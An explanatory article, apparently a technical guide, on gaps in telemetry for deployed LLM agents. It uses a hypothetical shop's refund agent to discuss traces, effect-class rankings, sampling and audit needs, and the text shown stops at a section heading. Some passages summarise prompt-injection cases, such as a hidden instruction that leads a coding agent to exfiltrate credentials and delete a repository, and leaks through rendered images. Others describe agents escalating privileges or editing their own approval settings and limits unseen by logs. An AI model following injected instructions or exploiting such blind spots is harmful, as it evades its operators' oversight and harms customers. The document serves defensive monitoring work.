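# Missing telemetry in deployed LLM systems: when a gap should block release and when it is acceptable debt

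## What telemetry at the model boundary is, and how gaps in it become debt

Telemetry is the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits about itself. In a system built on a large language model (LLM), ordinary software passes text to the model, reads its output and runs any tool the output names. The model boundary consists of the points where text enters or leaves the model and where software turns its output into an action. Teams often reach release day with some of these points unrecorded. They then have to hold the release, restrict what the system may do, or ship it and add the missing telemetry later.

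A hypothetical shop illustrates the choice. Its support agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. Each month, the agent makes 40,000 order lookups, writes 8,000 ticket notes, issues 3,000 refunds (average $60, cap $200), runs code 1,000 times in a sandbox with network access, and grants staff roles 20 times. The refunds total about $180,000 a month, and about one action in 2,600 is a role grant.

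### One refund, from message to payment

A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. Between that message and the payment, the shop can make or miss a record at each of these points:

1. The application assembles the model's input from the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a passage from the refund policy. If it stores only the message, nobody can later see which version of the policy the model received.
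2. The model returns text, in this case a structured request to look up the order. A record that carries a product name without the exact model version will hide a vendor's update behind that name.
3. The agent's runtime, the program that surrounds the model, parses the request, queries the order database and puts the answer into the model's next input. A log of the query without the answer leaves out what the next step depended on.
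4. The model returns a request to refund $60, and a guardrail, a rule in ordinary code, compares the amount with the $200 cap. A team that logs only refusals cannot tell a refund that passed the check from one that went round it.
5. The runtime calls the payment service. Suppose the call times out and a software library tries again. A log with one line per model request shows one refund, while the payment service may have received two.
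6. The payment service moves the money, writes an entry in its own ledger and returns a confirmation number. If the runtime discards the number, anyone who later compares the two systems has to match refunds by amount and time.
7. The agent adds a ticket note, stores a line about the customer in its memory and tells the customer that the money is on its way. That last message is model output, and it could read exactly the same if the payment had failed.

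A path is a route from the model's output to an effect, such as the refund tool or the code sandbox. A span is the record of one timed step along a path, such as the call to the payment service, and a trace is the collection of spans from one run. Both terms come from distributed software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for such data, defines a trace in its *Observability primer* as the record of one request as it moves through several services. Under its conventions for AI applications, every agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a span. These records may still be stored separately. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining several logs. The join is straightforward if every step passes a run identifier to the next.

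Internal telemetry covers what happens between input and action: the model version, the guardrail's decision, any writes to memory and, where the vendor exposes it, the model's reasoning text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log much of this, including rejected plans and how retrieved documents influenced a decision, as well as tool calls and their outcomes.

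The payment is a side effect, a change that the action leaves in the world outside the model. Tools that modify external environments rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites. A permission change alters what the agent, or anyone else, may do afterwards. The shop's 20 role grants move no money, but a wrong one can give the refund tool to someone who should not have it, so permission changes are the highest of the five effect classes a team can use to rank its paths.

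A receipt is a record, usually signed, that something other than the model produces as evidence that a particular action took place. The payment service's confirmation number resembles a receipt but is weaker and unsigned. The service's ledger is an independent record because neither the agent nor its runtime can alter it.

A log entry can contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "covered" actions, which appear in the record, from "recoverable" actions, which have enough surviving fields to be reconstructed. A database call logged without its arguments is covered but not recoverable. The paper also shows that a rule becomes undecidable if the record format omits a field the rule depends on, however many events the log holds. If the shop required a manager's approval for refunds above $100 and no span had a field for approvals,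 the logs of 3,000 refunds could not show whether the shop had followed the rule. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same difficulty in assigning responsibility, since a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which user request authorised its recipient.

### Where the term comes from

Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability into control theory in 1960. A system is observable if an outsider can infer its internal state from its outputs. If two different internal histories produce identical outputs, part of the system is unobservable. By the same test, the shop's telemetry has a gap if it would be identical for a month with 20 role grants and a month with 21.

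Software engineers loosened the definition. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* describes it as a measure of how well people can understand and explain any state their system gets into, including states nobody predicted, without shipping new code. The chapter, whose writers sell observability tools themselves, objects to vendors using the word as a synonym for telemetry. The distinction matters because a team can collect a great deal of data and still be unable to tell who received a refund.

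Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in a 1992 report on WyCash, a portfolio management system, according to his own list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. A shortcut speeds up delivery now but makes later changes harder, much as interest adds to a loan. In February 2023, Stack Overflow's *Monitoring debt builds up faster than software teams can pay it off* applied the metaphor to teams that ship with too little monitoring. It argues that this debt can be harder to fix than ordinary technical debt, because whoever fixes it needs to know both the monitoring tools and what normal behaviour looked like in code that others may have written. The article's evidence is one practitioner's experience, including a week that a very senior engineer spent untangling dependencies in a year-old code base with three services.

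In a ten-minute talk at the Observability Summit North America on 22 May 2026, the DevOps engineer Spoorthi Palakshaiah used the term "observability debt" more narrowly than the 2023 article did. *Observability Debt* (Palakshaiah, 2026) applies it to telemetry whose meaning has drifted because the system changed and the dashboards did not. The slides specify that this is "not missing telemetry". In the talk's worked example, a team moves slow work out of a web request and into a queue. The request now returns at once, so measured latency falls by 64% to 89 milliseconds and the dashboard turns green. Meanwhile, users wait four to eight seconds, and 15% of the queued jobs fail without raising an error. These numbers illustrate how the drift happens, but the slides give no source for their broader claims, such as detection times three times longer.

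### Telemetry never built, and telemetry that no longer fits

Both kinds of gap count as observability debt in a release decision, but they have different causes and teams find them in different ways.

Telemetry that nobody built is the simpler case. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that developers on Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, had no distributed tracing or searchable history, only a rolling window of recent log lines that they had to poll. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a gap in regulated finance that was harder to fix. The tools' call signatures had no place for a case or session identifier, so tying actions to cases meant retrofitting every interface. The paper concludes that auditability has to be part of the design before anyone builds the tools. Sometimes the team can't collect the missing data at all. *Guidelines for Empirical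 Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many commercial hosted agents show the customer the final answer but none of the tool calls behind it.

Protecting a log against tampering does not expose this kind of gap. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. Theodoro (2026) observes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that the chain stays intact when an entry was never written.

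Drift is harder to notice because the records keep arriving. Suppose the shop moves refunds into a queue. The refund tool now returns "accepted" within milliseconds, the span closes as a success, and a separate worker pays the customer an hour later or fails to. The monthly chart still shows 3,000 successful refunds, although "successful" now means only that a request joined the queue. Somebody has to compare the span's status with what the payment service did, because a check that the span exists would still pass.

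Two papers by the same three researchers apply the debt idea to agents directly. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that agents differ from earlier software because uncertain output now carries delegated authority: the wording of a prompt can determine which record changes or which customer receives a decision. The companion paper, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, lists missing traces and absent release gates among the signs of "observability and governance debt" and models how such debt grows. Each component of debt, d, has a score between 0 and 1, and from one period to the next

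d(next) = (1 − φR)·d + α·X·Q·(1 − G) + ζ·V·E,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. R is the effort the team puts into repair. X is the pressure to make changes, Q the share of changes made as quick patches, and G the maturity of the team's controls. V is how much the underlying platform changes, and E how exposed the system is to those changes. The Greek letters are weights.

The middle term multiplies changes, shortcuts and weak controls, so the team creates new debt only when all three are present. The last term includes nothing the team did in the current period. For example, a vendor can replace a model or change an interface so that existing telemetry no longer fits. A system released with no gaps can therefore develop them even if its own code doesn't change.

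The model has a serious limit as a guide to release decisions. Its scores are a team's own ratings, and the overall index is essentially a weighted average of the components. An average is useful for estimating how much repair work has piled up, but it can hide 20 unrecorded role grants among 40,000 well-recorded lookups.

Unlike repaying a debt, adding the missing recording later doesn't fully fix the problem, because it captures only future events. Nian and colleagues point out that reconstruction after the fact cannot supply fields that nobody captured. If the shop ships without recording role grants and fixes this after three months, its telemetry will never include the roughly 60 grants made in that time. That information is permanently lost unless another system recorded it.

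### What NIST found, and what it left open

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official survey of the problem, published in March 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025. The participants were about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted their remarks by theme.

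Workshop participants repeatedly mentioned missing standards. One described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and another said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know what to do once monitoring had flagged an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also list fragmented logging as a barrier. When components run on separate machines, it is difficult to collect their logs into a single record, and communication delays prevent anyone from capturing every agent's state at the same instant. The shop's refund already passes through the application, the model vendor, the order database and the payment service. Operational monitoring, which includes this barrier, received a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the literature, so the evidence on logging is thinner than the report's size suggests.

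The third finding is that monitoring can itself threaten privacy and security. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and timestamps combined with details of an agent's activity can identify a user even if the log doesn't name them. A complete trace of the cracked-kettle refund would hold the customer's complaint, address and purchase history. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes keeping one common record of the action and deriving restricted views from it, all tied to the same identifier, so that a finance reviewer sees the amount and the approval without the conversation. Because a company can limit who reads which fields, privacy is a poor reason for having no record that the refund happened.

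NIST AI 800-4 presents its catalogue of problems as its main contribution and sets no release threshold. It lists the need for baselines and "deviation thresholds" as one of the gaps, so a team cannot cite it to justify either shipping with 1% of refunds unrecorded or refusing to.

### How common the gaps are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found that, of 30 widely used agents, 10 provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning, 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces, and 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a rate limit. The index is based on public documentation and correspondence with developers, not tests of running deployments. For many business products, it could not establish whether monitoring of individual runs exists. The figures therefore describe what vendors disclose and may understate what customers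 can switch on.

*AgentLogs* (2026) comes closer to a measurement because it is a dataset of actual sessions by coding agents on GitHub, with more than 28 million tool calls. In 25.3% of sessions, the record doesn't include which model ran. This figure covers one missing field of internal telemetry on one platform, and doesn't estimate how many actions went unlogged. The 617 security findings that Nian and colleagues report from a scan of six open-source agent projects are an even less direct measure. These findings are weaknesses such as unvalidated tool inputs, which the paper uses as indirect evidence that auditing would fail.

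Industry surveys offer more dramatic numbers but deserve little weight. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software vendor AvePoint, reports that 21.1% of organisations cannot account for unsanctioned agent activity. That figure concerns agents that employees adopt without permission, which is a different problem from gaps in a system the company built. The market-research firm IDC (2026) says that the record of what an agent did "often doesn't exist at all" but gives no rate. Such material is typical of the field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI make claims about production use without evaluating them.

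None of these figures measures the share of actions that deployed agents leave unrecorded, so the shop can't use them as an industry average for its own gap. It has to count its refunds in both the payment ledger and the traces, and check whether each total is 3,000.

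## List every path and rank it by what it can change

The shop can compare its traces with the payment ledger because it already knows that refunds go through the payment service. It cannot do this for a path that nobody has listed, so a team needs to list its paths before it can measure any gap. It also needs to rank them by what they can change, because an unrecorded role grant matters far more than an unrecorded order lookup.

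### Building the inventory

The list can start from the agent's source code, but a code search can fail to identify most destructive tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studies tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to AI applications. Two people reviewed 40 code repositories by hand and identified 319 destructive tools among 1,519. The study's automatic extractor found 188 of the 319 and flagged only 54 as destructive. The tools it missed were often registered by a framework wrapper or generated from a table.

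A more reliable inventory starts from the running system and covers seven places:

1. Declared tools. Every MCP server that offers tools answers a standard request for its tool list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, the list may change over time and may depend on the credentials sent with the request. The team should therefore use the credentials that the released agent will have, and repeat the request after each update.
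2. Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search. Their traffic doesn't cross the company's own network. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the limits that administrators set on outgoing connections do not apply to web search, web fetching or MCP tools, as Anthropic warns.
3. Shells and code sandboxes. Each is one tool with many possible effects, so the team should list the network addresses, folders and credentials available inside it. Tools that operate a browser or a whole screen need the same treatment. Anthropic cautions that Cowork's computer use acts on the screen "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".
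4. Sub-agents, which the main agent starts or instructs. Their tools belong in the inventory even if the main agent cannot call them directly.
5. Memory, which carries text from one run into later ones. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that in cloud sessions, what comes up in a task also carries over to the user's ordinary chats. An effect can therefore surface in a different part of the product.
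6. Configuration files, including settings and standing instructions. Claude can update a folder's instructions on its own during a Cowork session.
7. Links and images that a client fetches automatically. If a chat window displays images, it requests each one from the address in the model's text, without any tool call.

Each entry should also name the credential the path uses. According to Anthropic, when Claude acts through a connector, which links it to an outside service, it inherits the member's permissions in that service. The same connector can therefore do more for an administrator than for a trainee. If the shop's agent runs under one shared account, that account's permissions limit what the agent can do, regardless of the tool's description.

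The team can then check the list by starting with the resources an agent might affect. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) lists nine: files, shells and processes, the network, browsers, credentials, cloud resources, code repositories, memory stores and physical devices. For each one, somebody should be able to say which paths reach it or why none does. Chen and colleagues also note that a tool's behaviour may exceed its declared interface, so this check should use the access the tool actually has. *AgentFlow* (2026) can help with part of the work by analysing an agent's program and listing the prompts, models, tools, memory and other agents attached to each agent. But it works from the program, so it would not reveal an image that a customer's browser fetches.

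The exercise adds two paths to the five the shop already counts. The agent writes lines to its memory, and it sends replies that a customer's chat window may render with images.

### The five effect classes

The team can place a path in one of the five classes by asking the questions in this table from the bottom row up and stopping at the first "yes".

| Effect class | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|
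| Text only | Does the output go only to a person who decides what to do with it? | A draft reply for a staff member |
| Read | Does the path only fetch data from systems the company controls? | An order lookup |
| Reversible change | Does the path change something that staff can fully restore? | A ticket note |
| Irreversible or external change | Does the effect leave the company's systems, or is it impossible to undo? | A $60 refund |
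| Permission change | Does the action alter what the agent, or anyone else, may do afterwards? | A staff role grant |

Other researchers have built similar scales. *Ajar* (2026) sets its harm tiers by whether anyone can undo an effect and how far the effect reaches. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds privilege. Of the 24 office tools it grades, only file sharing reaches the top level, because sharing a file changes who has access to it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes and ranks permission changes above moving money. Its only class above permission changes covers creating sub-agents and granting credentials to another agent. The five-class scale counts these actions as permission changes when they extend someone's access.

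These scales reflect their designers' judgement, so their agreement is weak evidence about actual losses. The better reason to rank permission changes highest is that their damage has no built-in limit. A wrong refund costs the shop at most $200, but one wrong role grant can lead to many such refunds, and revoking the role afterwards does not recover the money.

The classes rank kinds of effect, so an individual action can do less harm than one in a lower class. For example, letting a new colleague view the ticket queue does less harm than deleting the order database, even though permission changes rank above irreversible actions. A team can still order paths within a class by the amount at stake. It should not lower the class of role grants on the assumption that most are trivial, because if their telemetry is missing, nobody can tell a harmless grant from one that gave someone access to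 the refund tool.

The line between reversible and irreversible changes is less settled. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts case notes as reversible, whereas *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* counts appending text to a file as irreversible. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, has an intermediate category for effects where the software can restore the agent's state but the result may already be visible outside the system. When the shop's agent saves a ticket note that only staff read, they can delete it. If saving the note also emails the customer, the path makes an external change.

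A tool can belong to different classes depending on how the agent calls it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk tiers to a call together with its arguments, so a narrow search and a broad one can rank differently. Before release, the team doesn't know which arguments the model will choose, so it should classify the tool by the most harmful arguments the software would accept. The $200 refund cap limits those arguments because ordinary code enforces it, but a prompt instruction to keep refunds small does not limit them.

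### Reads that carry data out

A read doesn't change stored data, but the request can carry information to whoever receives it. Suppose the agent fetches an outside web page using a URL that contains a customer's email address. The site's owner now has that email address in a server log, even if the page doesn't exist. The path therefore belongs among the irreversible or external changes. This is why the test for a read specifies systems the company controls.

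A scale based only on changes to stored data misses this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools into pure, read, write and destructive, and defines a read as looking at the state without changing it. It rightly counts a sent email as destructive because the recipients have read it, but a web fetch would still count as a read under that definition.

The danger depends on what else the agent can do. An article on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three may follow an instruction hidden in a document and send private data to the document's author. The shop's agent has all three, because it reads the order database, receives messages from strangers and runs code with network access. The article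 concludes that risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

Automatically fetched images are the easiest outgoing path to overlook. *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports a case in which a coding assistant leaked secrets from private code repositories through the images it displayed. The fix disabled image rendering altogether. An inventory of tool calls would not have included this path.

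Designers can narrow such paths. Cowork's web fetch tool, for example, accepts only addresses that come from search results or that the user has shared, which makes it harder for the model to compose an address containing private data. The MCP specification also recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it. This works better when the user is an employee than it does for the shop's agent, whose users are customers who should not see internal data or approve internal requests.

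### What a tool's own label is worth

It would save work if each tool declared its own effect class. MCP comes close with four annotations that a server's developer can attach to a tool. Model Context Protocol's published type definitions for the July 2026 version give these meanings and defaults:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
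| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, beyond adding things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent annotations apply only to tools that are not read-only. By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that may make destructive changes, repeat them on each retry, and reach the outside world. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many revisions to the protocol since November 2025 but none to the annotations.

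The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server's developer writes them and can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The March 2026 article recommends network controls or sandboxing to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

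*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Every server that offered tools had annotations on either all of them or none, so a missing annotation reflects the developer's habits and very little about the particular tool.

Honest annotations can also mislead, because an action that only adds something may still be irreversible. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, and granting a role may only add a row to a table, so a careful developer could truthfully mark both as non-destructive. None of the four annotations indicates whether a tool changes permissions. A team can raise a path's class based on an annotation, but it should inspect the tool before lowering the class. *L3M* is stricter and calculates each tool's tier from its effects, never accepting a tier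 that the tool declares.

Claude Cowork applies MCP's cautious default through an approval rule. On Team and Enterprise plans, members must by default approve connector tools that can write for each task in which they are used. Anthropic exempts a read-only tool only if its connector annotates it as such. Most custom connectors have no annotations, so the rule covers all their tools, including harmless ones. MCP's own defaults are less binding in practice because clients vary in how strictly they follow them.

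The rule still depends on the connector labeling its tools correctly, since a tool that writes would be exempt if it were wrongly labeled read-only. In Manual mode, Cowork asks the user before running any tool set to "Needs approval". In Auto mode, it runs the same tool without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and in Skip mode it always runs it without asking. New tasks start in Auto by default on Team plans but not on Enterprise plans. A team that relies on Cowork's approvals therefore has to check which mode its members use.

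Systems rely heavily on client-side approval because few servers add their own. After correcting for the tools its extractor missed, *When Neither Side Confirms* estimates that about 90% of destructive MCP tools have no server-side confirmation step.

### A path takes the highest class it can reach

Restricting one tool does not restrict others that can do the same thing. Anthropic warns in its guide that if a user tells Cowork to ask before using a particular tool, Claude may get the same information through a different one without asking. A path's class should therefore depend on everything it can lead to.

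The calculation treats the system as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. It has four steps:

1. Draw a point for every tool, agent, data store and service in the inventory.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another if the first can call the second, or can change something the second acts on.
3. Number the effect classes from 1 (text only) to 5 (permission change), and give each point the class of what it can do by itself.
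4. Start at a path, follow the arrows until no new points appear, and take the highest class among all the points visited.

In symbols, if R(p) is the set of points reachable from path p, including p itself, and c(v) is the class of point v, then

class(p) = max c(v), for all v in R(p).

*X-AgentRed* (2026) uses a similar graph to test personal agents. It checks tools in pairs to see whether the effect of one could satisfy a condition the other needs, then combines the pairs into longer chains. This is easier than imagining every chain directly.

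The shop's code sandbox ranks as a permission change, class 5, because that is the highest class of effect it can have. Staff think of it as a read tool because the agent uses it to do sums on order data and the sandbox erases its files after each run. Without network access, it would belong in class 2. But the shop gave it network access so that scripts could download software packages, and that access also lets it send data to the internet, a class 4 effect, and connect to the role service, which is class 5.

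| Path | Actions a month | Class by itself | Highest class it can reach |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Order lookup | 40,000 | Read | Read |
| Ticket note | 8,000 | Reversible change | Reversible change |
| Refund | 3,000 | Irreversible or external change | Irreversible or external change |
| Code run | 1,000 | Read | Permission change |
| Role grant | 20 | Permission change | Permission change |

The shop now has 1,020 actions a month on paths that could change permissions, compared with the 20 it started with. Nearly all the code runs are probably harmless arithmetic, but without a record of their network requests, the shop cannot tell which of them contacted the role service.

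An arrow shows that something is possible, which can overstate the risk. *X-AgentRed* points out that a tool may need further conditions before it can run. For example, the role service might require a credential that the sandbox lacks. The team should test this by sending a harmless request from inside the sandbox. If the service refuses it, the team can remove the arrow, and the sandbox drops to class 4. Removing internet access as well lowers it to class 2. *AgentLens* (2026) similarly treats guardrails as constraints on whether a route is feasible, and also considers how someone might bypass them.

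For this ranking, the search through the graph should stop when control returns to the main model, because the model's next request is a separate action with its own path and record. For example, the result of an order lookup goes back to the model, which might then request a role grant. If that request counted as part of the lookup's path, almost every path would reach the role service and the ranking would be useless. Anything that a script or sub-agent does before control returns still counts. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that reads text messages and passes a malicious instruction to a second agent, which manages system settings and can uninstall apps. The path for reading a message, which seems to be a read-only action, therefore includes everything the second agent can do.

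Security analysis often needs the arrows that pass through the model. *AgentFlow*, for instance, looks for prompts that could influence a sensitive tool's inputs. A graph with these arrows helps to find attacks, while a graph without them shows what a missing record could hide.

Taking the maximum is also limited because it treats each path separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that several agents together can gain capabilities that none of them has alone, and recommends testing for these across the whole system. The calculated class is therefore a minimum, and a dangerous combination is a reason to raise it.

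### Indirect permission changes

A role grant is easy to recognise as a permission change, but other actions can change permissions without touching the role service. If an agent can write to its own approval settings, an ordinary file edit can remove the need for approval from everything it does next. Johann Rehberger disclosed a flaw of this kind in a coding assistant in 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that sensibly designed agents had since restricted changes to their own settings. Sharing a file or altering the rules on who may modify a code repository also changes permissions indirectly.

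The most direct way to find these paths is to search the graph backwards. The team lists everything its permission checks read, such as the role database, group memberships, approval settings and the guardrails' configuration, then looks for every path that can write to any of them. Each of those paths counts as a permission change, regardless of the tool's name.

Instructions and memory need more care because they usually influence the model without controlling the software around it. If the guardrail's code enforces the refund cap, a misleading line in the agent's memory cannot raise it. Writing that line is then a reversible change, although the shop should still record it to explain later decisions. But if only a sentence in the agent's instructions prevents a role grant, rewriting that sentence changes what the agent may do. Memory deserves particular attention because none of the twelve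 agent defence systems that Chen and colleagues reviewed explicitly protected memory integrity.

An indirect change to the shop's refund cap could escape notice. Suppose the $200 limit sits in a configuration file, in a folder that the code sandbox can write to. A script could raise the limit to $1,000, and the guardrail would approve a $900 refund and log it as within the cap. The role service would show nothing unusual, because nobody's role had changed. Even if the shop disconnected the sandbox from the role service, the sandbox would still rank as a permission change until the shop made that folder read-only.

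## What traces record, and where they stop

The inventory shows that the shop's code sandbox could reach the role service or raise the refund cap. Staff would open a particular run's trace to find out whether it did either. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and their attributes, the labelled values on each span. By default, a trace in this format records that the agent called the refund tool but omits the amount.

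### One refund as a trace

Under these conventions, the cracked-kettle run produces eight spans. The outer span covers the whole run, and the other seven sit inside it:

```
invoke_agent support_agent
├─ chat                         (model requests the order lookup)
├─ execute_tool look_up_order
├─ chat                         (model requests the refund)
├─ execute_tool issue_refund
├─ chat                         (model requests the ticket note)
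├─ execute_tool add_note
└─ chat                         (model writes the reply)
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the outer span, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the model and tool calls. In the April 2026 text, these are the main attributes of each:

| Span | Recorded if available | Recorded only if the team opts in |
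|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `chat` | Requested model; model that answered; token counts; reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | Tool name and type; call identifier; type of error, if any | Arguments and result |

The refund span therefore records a tool name, a start time and a duration, and shows no error. It lacks the order number, the amount and the payment service's confirmation number. Nian and colleagues would call this refund covered but not recoverable. From a month of such spans, the shop could count 3,000 refund calls but could not calculate the $180,000 refund total.

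The model's version is also easy to lose. The conventions have separate attributes for the model the application requested and the model that answered. Only the second reveals a vendor's update, and the conventions recommend it but don't require it.

The run has no span for the guardrail's comparison of $60 with the $200 cap or for the line the agent wrote to its memory. None of the eight standard operations listed in the April text is a guardrail check or a memory write, so the shop has to create those spans itself.

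The format is still changing. In May 2026, the database vendor Greptime (2026) noted that OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions still had "Development" status and no public date for becoming stable, although the general conventions, which then included them, had reached version 1.41. According to Wang (2026), the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless the team changes a setting, so two services that both "support OpenTelemetry" may use different names for the same thing.

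*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compares and ranks the libraries that produce these spans. Some convert the standard names into their own, and one sends every number as text. Another records tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each its own `execute_tool` span. If the shop used that library and counted `execute_tool issue_refund` spans, it would find zero refunds, with no error message. Groves works for Datadog, which sells a product that receives this data, and he presents the ranking as personal. But his advice to look at the raw spans before trusting a claim of compatibility is easy to follow.

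### Where a trace breaks

A trace continues into another program only if the caller sends the trace's identifier with its request and the receiving program uses it. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), when this doesn't happen with MCP tools, the client's and server's operations are both visible, but nothing connects them. If the shop's refund tool runs on an MCP server without this connection, the agent's trace contains a refund call and the server's trace contains a payment. When two customers each receive $60 within a few seconds of each other, staff cannot tell which conversation led to which payment.

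Sub-agents cause the same break when they run as separate services and start their own traces. If agents passed the identifier to one another, staff would not have to join logs in the way that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes. A conversation identifier is a fallback, but it is less specific than a run identifier, because two refund requests in one conversation would share the same value. Honeycomb, an observability vendor, requires a conversation identifier on every span so that its product can group all the traces from one conversation. OpenTelemetry expects the attribute only when it is available, so the team should set it explicitly.

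Work on the model provider's servers is harder to recover. When a provider runs a web search during a model call, the shop's software sends one request and receives one response, and the trace shows a `chat` span that took longer than usual. The response may list the searches, but the trace includes that list only if the team has opted in to recording messages. The problem is larger with a remote agent service, because one client-side `invoke_agent` span can cover dozens of steps on the provider's side.

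A span can also record a request without reliably recording its outcome. OpenTelemetry specifies recording a tool's result only if execution succeeded. If the payment call times out, the span ends with the error type "timeout" and no result, although the payment service may have paid the customer. If refunds go through a queue, the span can close as a success before the payment fails. In both cases, the span's status describes what the caller saw before it stopped waiting.

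In the last step, the exporter sends finished spans to storage. It usually holds them in memory and sends them in batches, so a crash destroys any it has not yet sent. The lost spans are consecutive, not a random sample, and often come from the run that caused the crash.

### What sampling costs

Many teams discard most of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps a fraction *s* of its traces at random, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful runs survives is

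P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With 10% sampling, s is 0.10:

| Harmful runs | Chance that at least one trace survives |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.95 |

After seven harmful runs, the shop therefore has roughly even odds of having any trace of the problem. On average, it would have 0.7 traces to work out what happened to seven customers. The formula applies only if each run is sampled independently. Seven harmful actions within a single run share one trace, so the chance of keeping a record of them is still 0.10.

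Trace sampling is most likely to miss rare actions entirely. If the 20 monthly role grants happen in separate runs, the shop keeps traces of two on average, and in about 12% of months it keeps none.

Sampling by effect class uses storage better. Suppose the shop keeps every refund, code run and role grant (4,020 actions a month) and 10% of its 48,000 monthly lookups and notes. It then stores 8,820 of its 52,020 monthly actions, or 17%, compared with 5,202 under flat 10% sampling. The real total would be somewhat higher, because keeping a whole refund run also keeps the lookups and notes inside it.

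Many systems decide whether to keep a trace when its first span opens, before anyone can know whether the run will include a role grant. To keep every run that includes one, the shop has to hold the spans until the run ends and then decide, which is called tail sampling. A common tail-sampling rule keeps every run with an error, but a wrong role grant that succeeds produces no error, so the rule has to list the tools whose runs should be kept.

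### What an auditor needs

Developers mostly use traces to find out why a run failed. An auditor examining a role grant is usually looking at a run that worked, and has to establish who authorised the grant, under which policy version, and with which credential.

The conventions have no standard attribute for any of these. TinyFish, an AI company, made a similar point in a commentary on the conventions, saying that the agent's name, identifier and version show which software ran, but not who delegated the task to it. The conventions also don't link a person's approval to the particular action it covered.

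Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarise some issue reports and update the documentation to match. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outsider and deletes the repository's history. The logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate, because the agent had permission to make each of them. They don't record that the developer had authorised only the summary and the documentation update.

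At the shop, the three missing facts affect a role grant in different ways:

- **Authoriser.** The conversation identifier shows which conversation came before the grant. It does not show whether the person in that conversation was entitled to ask for it.
- **Policy version.** If team leaders could hold refund rights until 1 March and only managers could afterwards, the auditor has to know which rule the software applied on the day.
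- **Credential.** If the agent shares a service account with other scripts, the role service's own log lists that account for every grant, whichever program made it.

The shop can add its own attributes for these. The runtime should copy the approval's identifier from the approval system, never from the model's text, because a model can write that a manager agreed when no manager did. The approval also has to specify the role and the recipient, or someone could cite it for a different grant. These attributes still come from the agent's own runtime, so they are weaker evidence than a signed record from another system.

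### Watching the agent from outside

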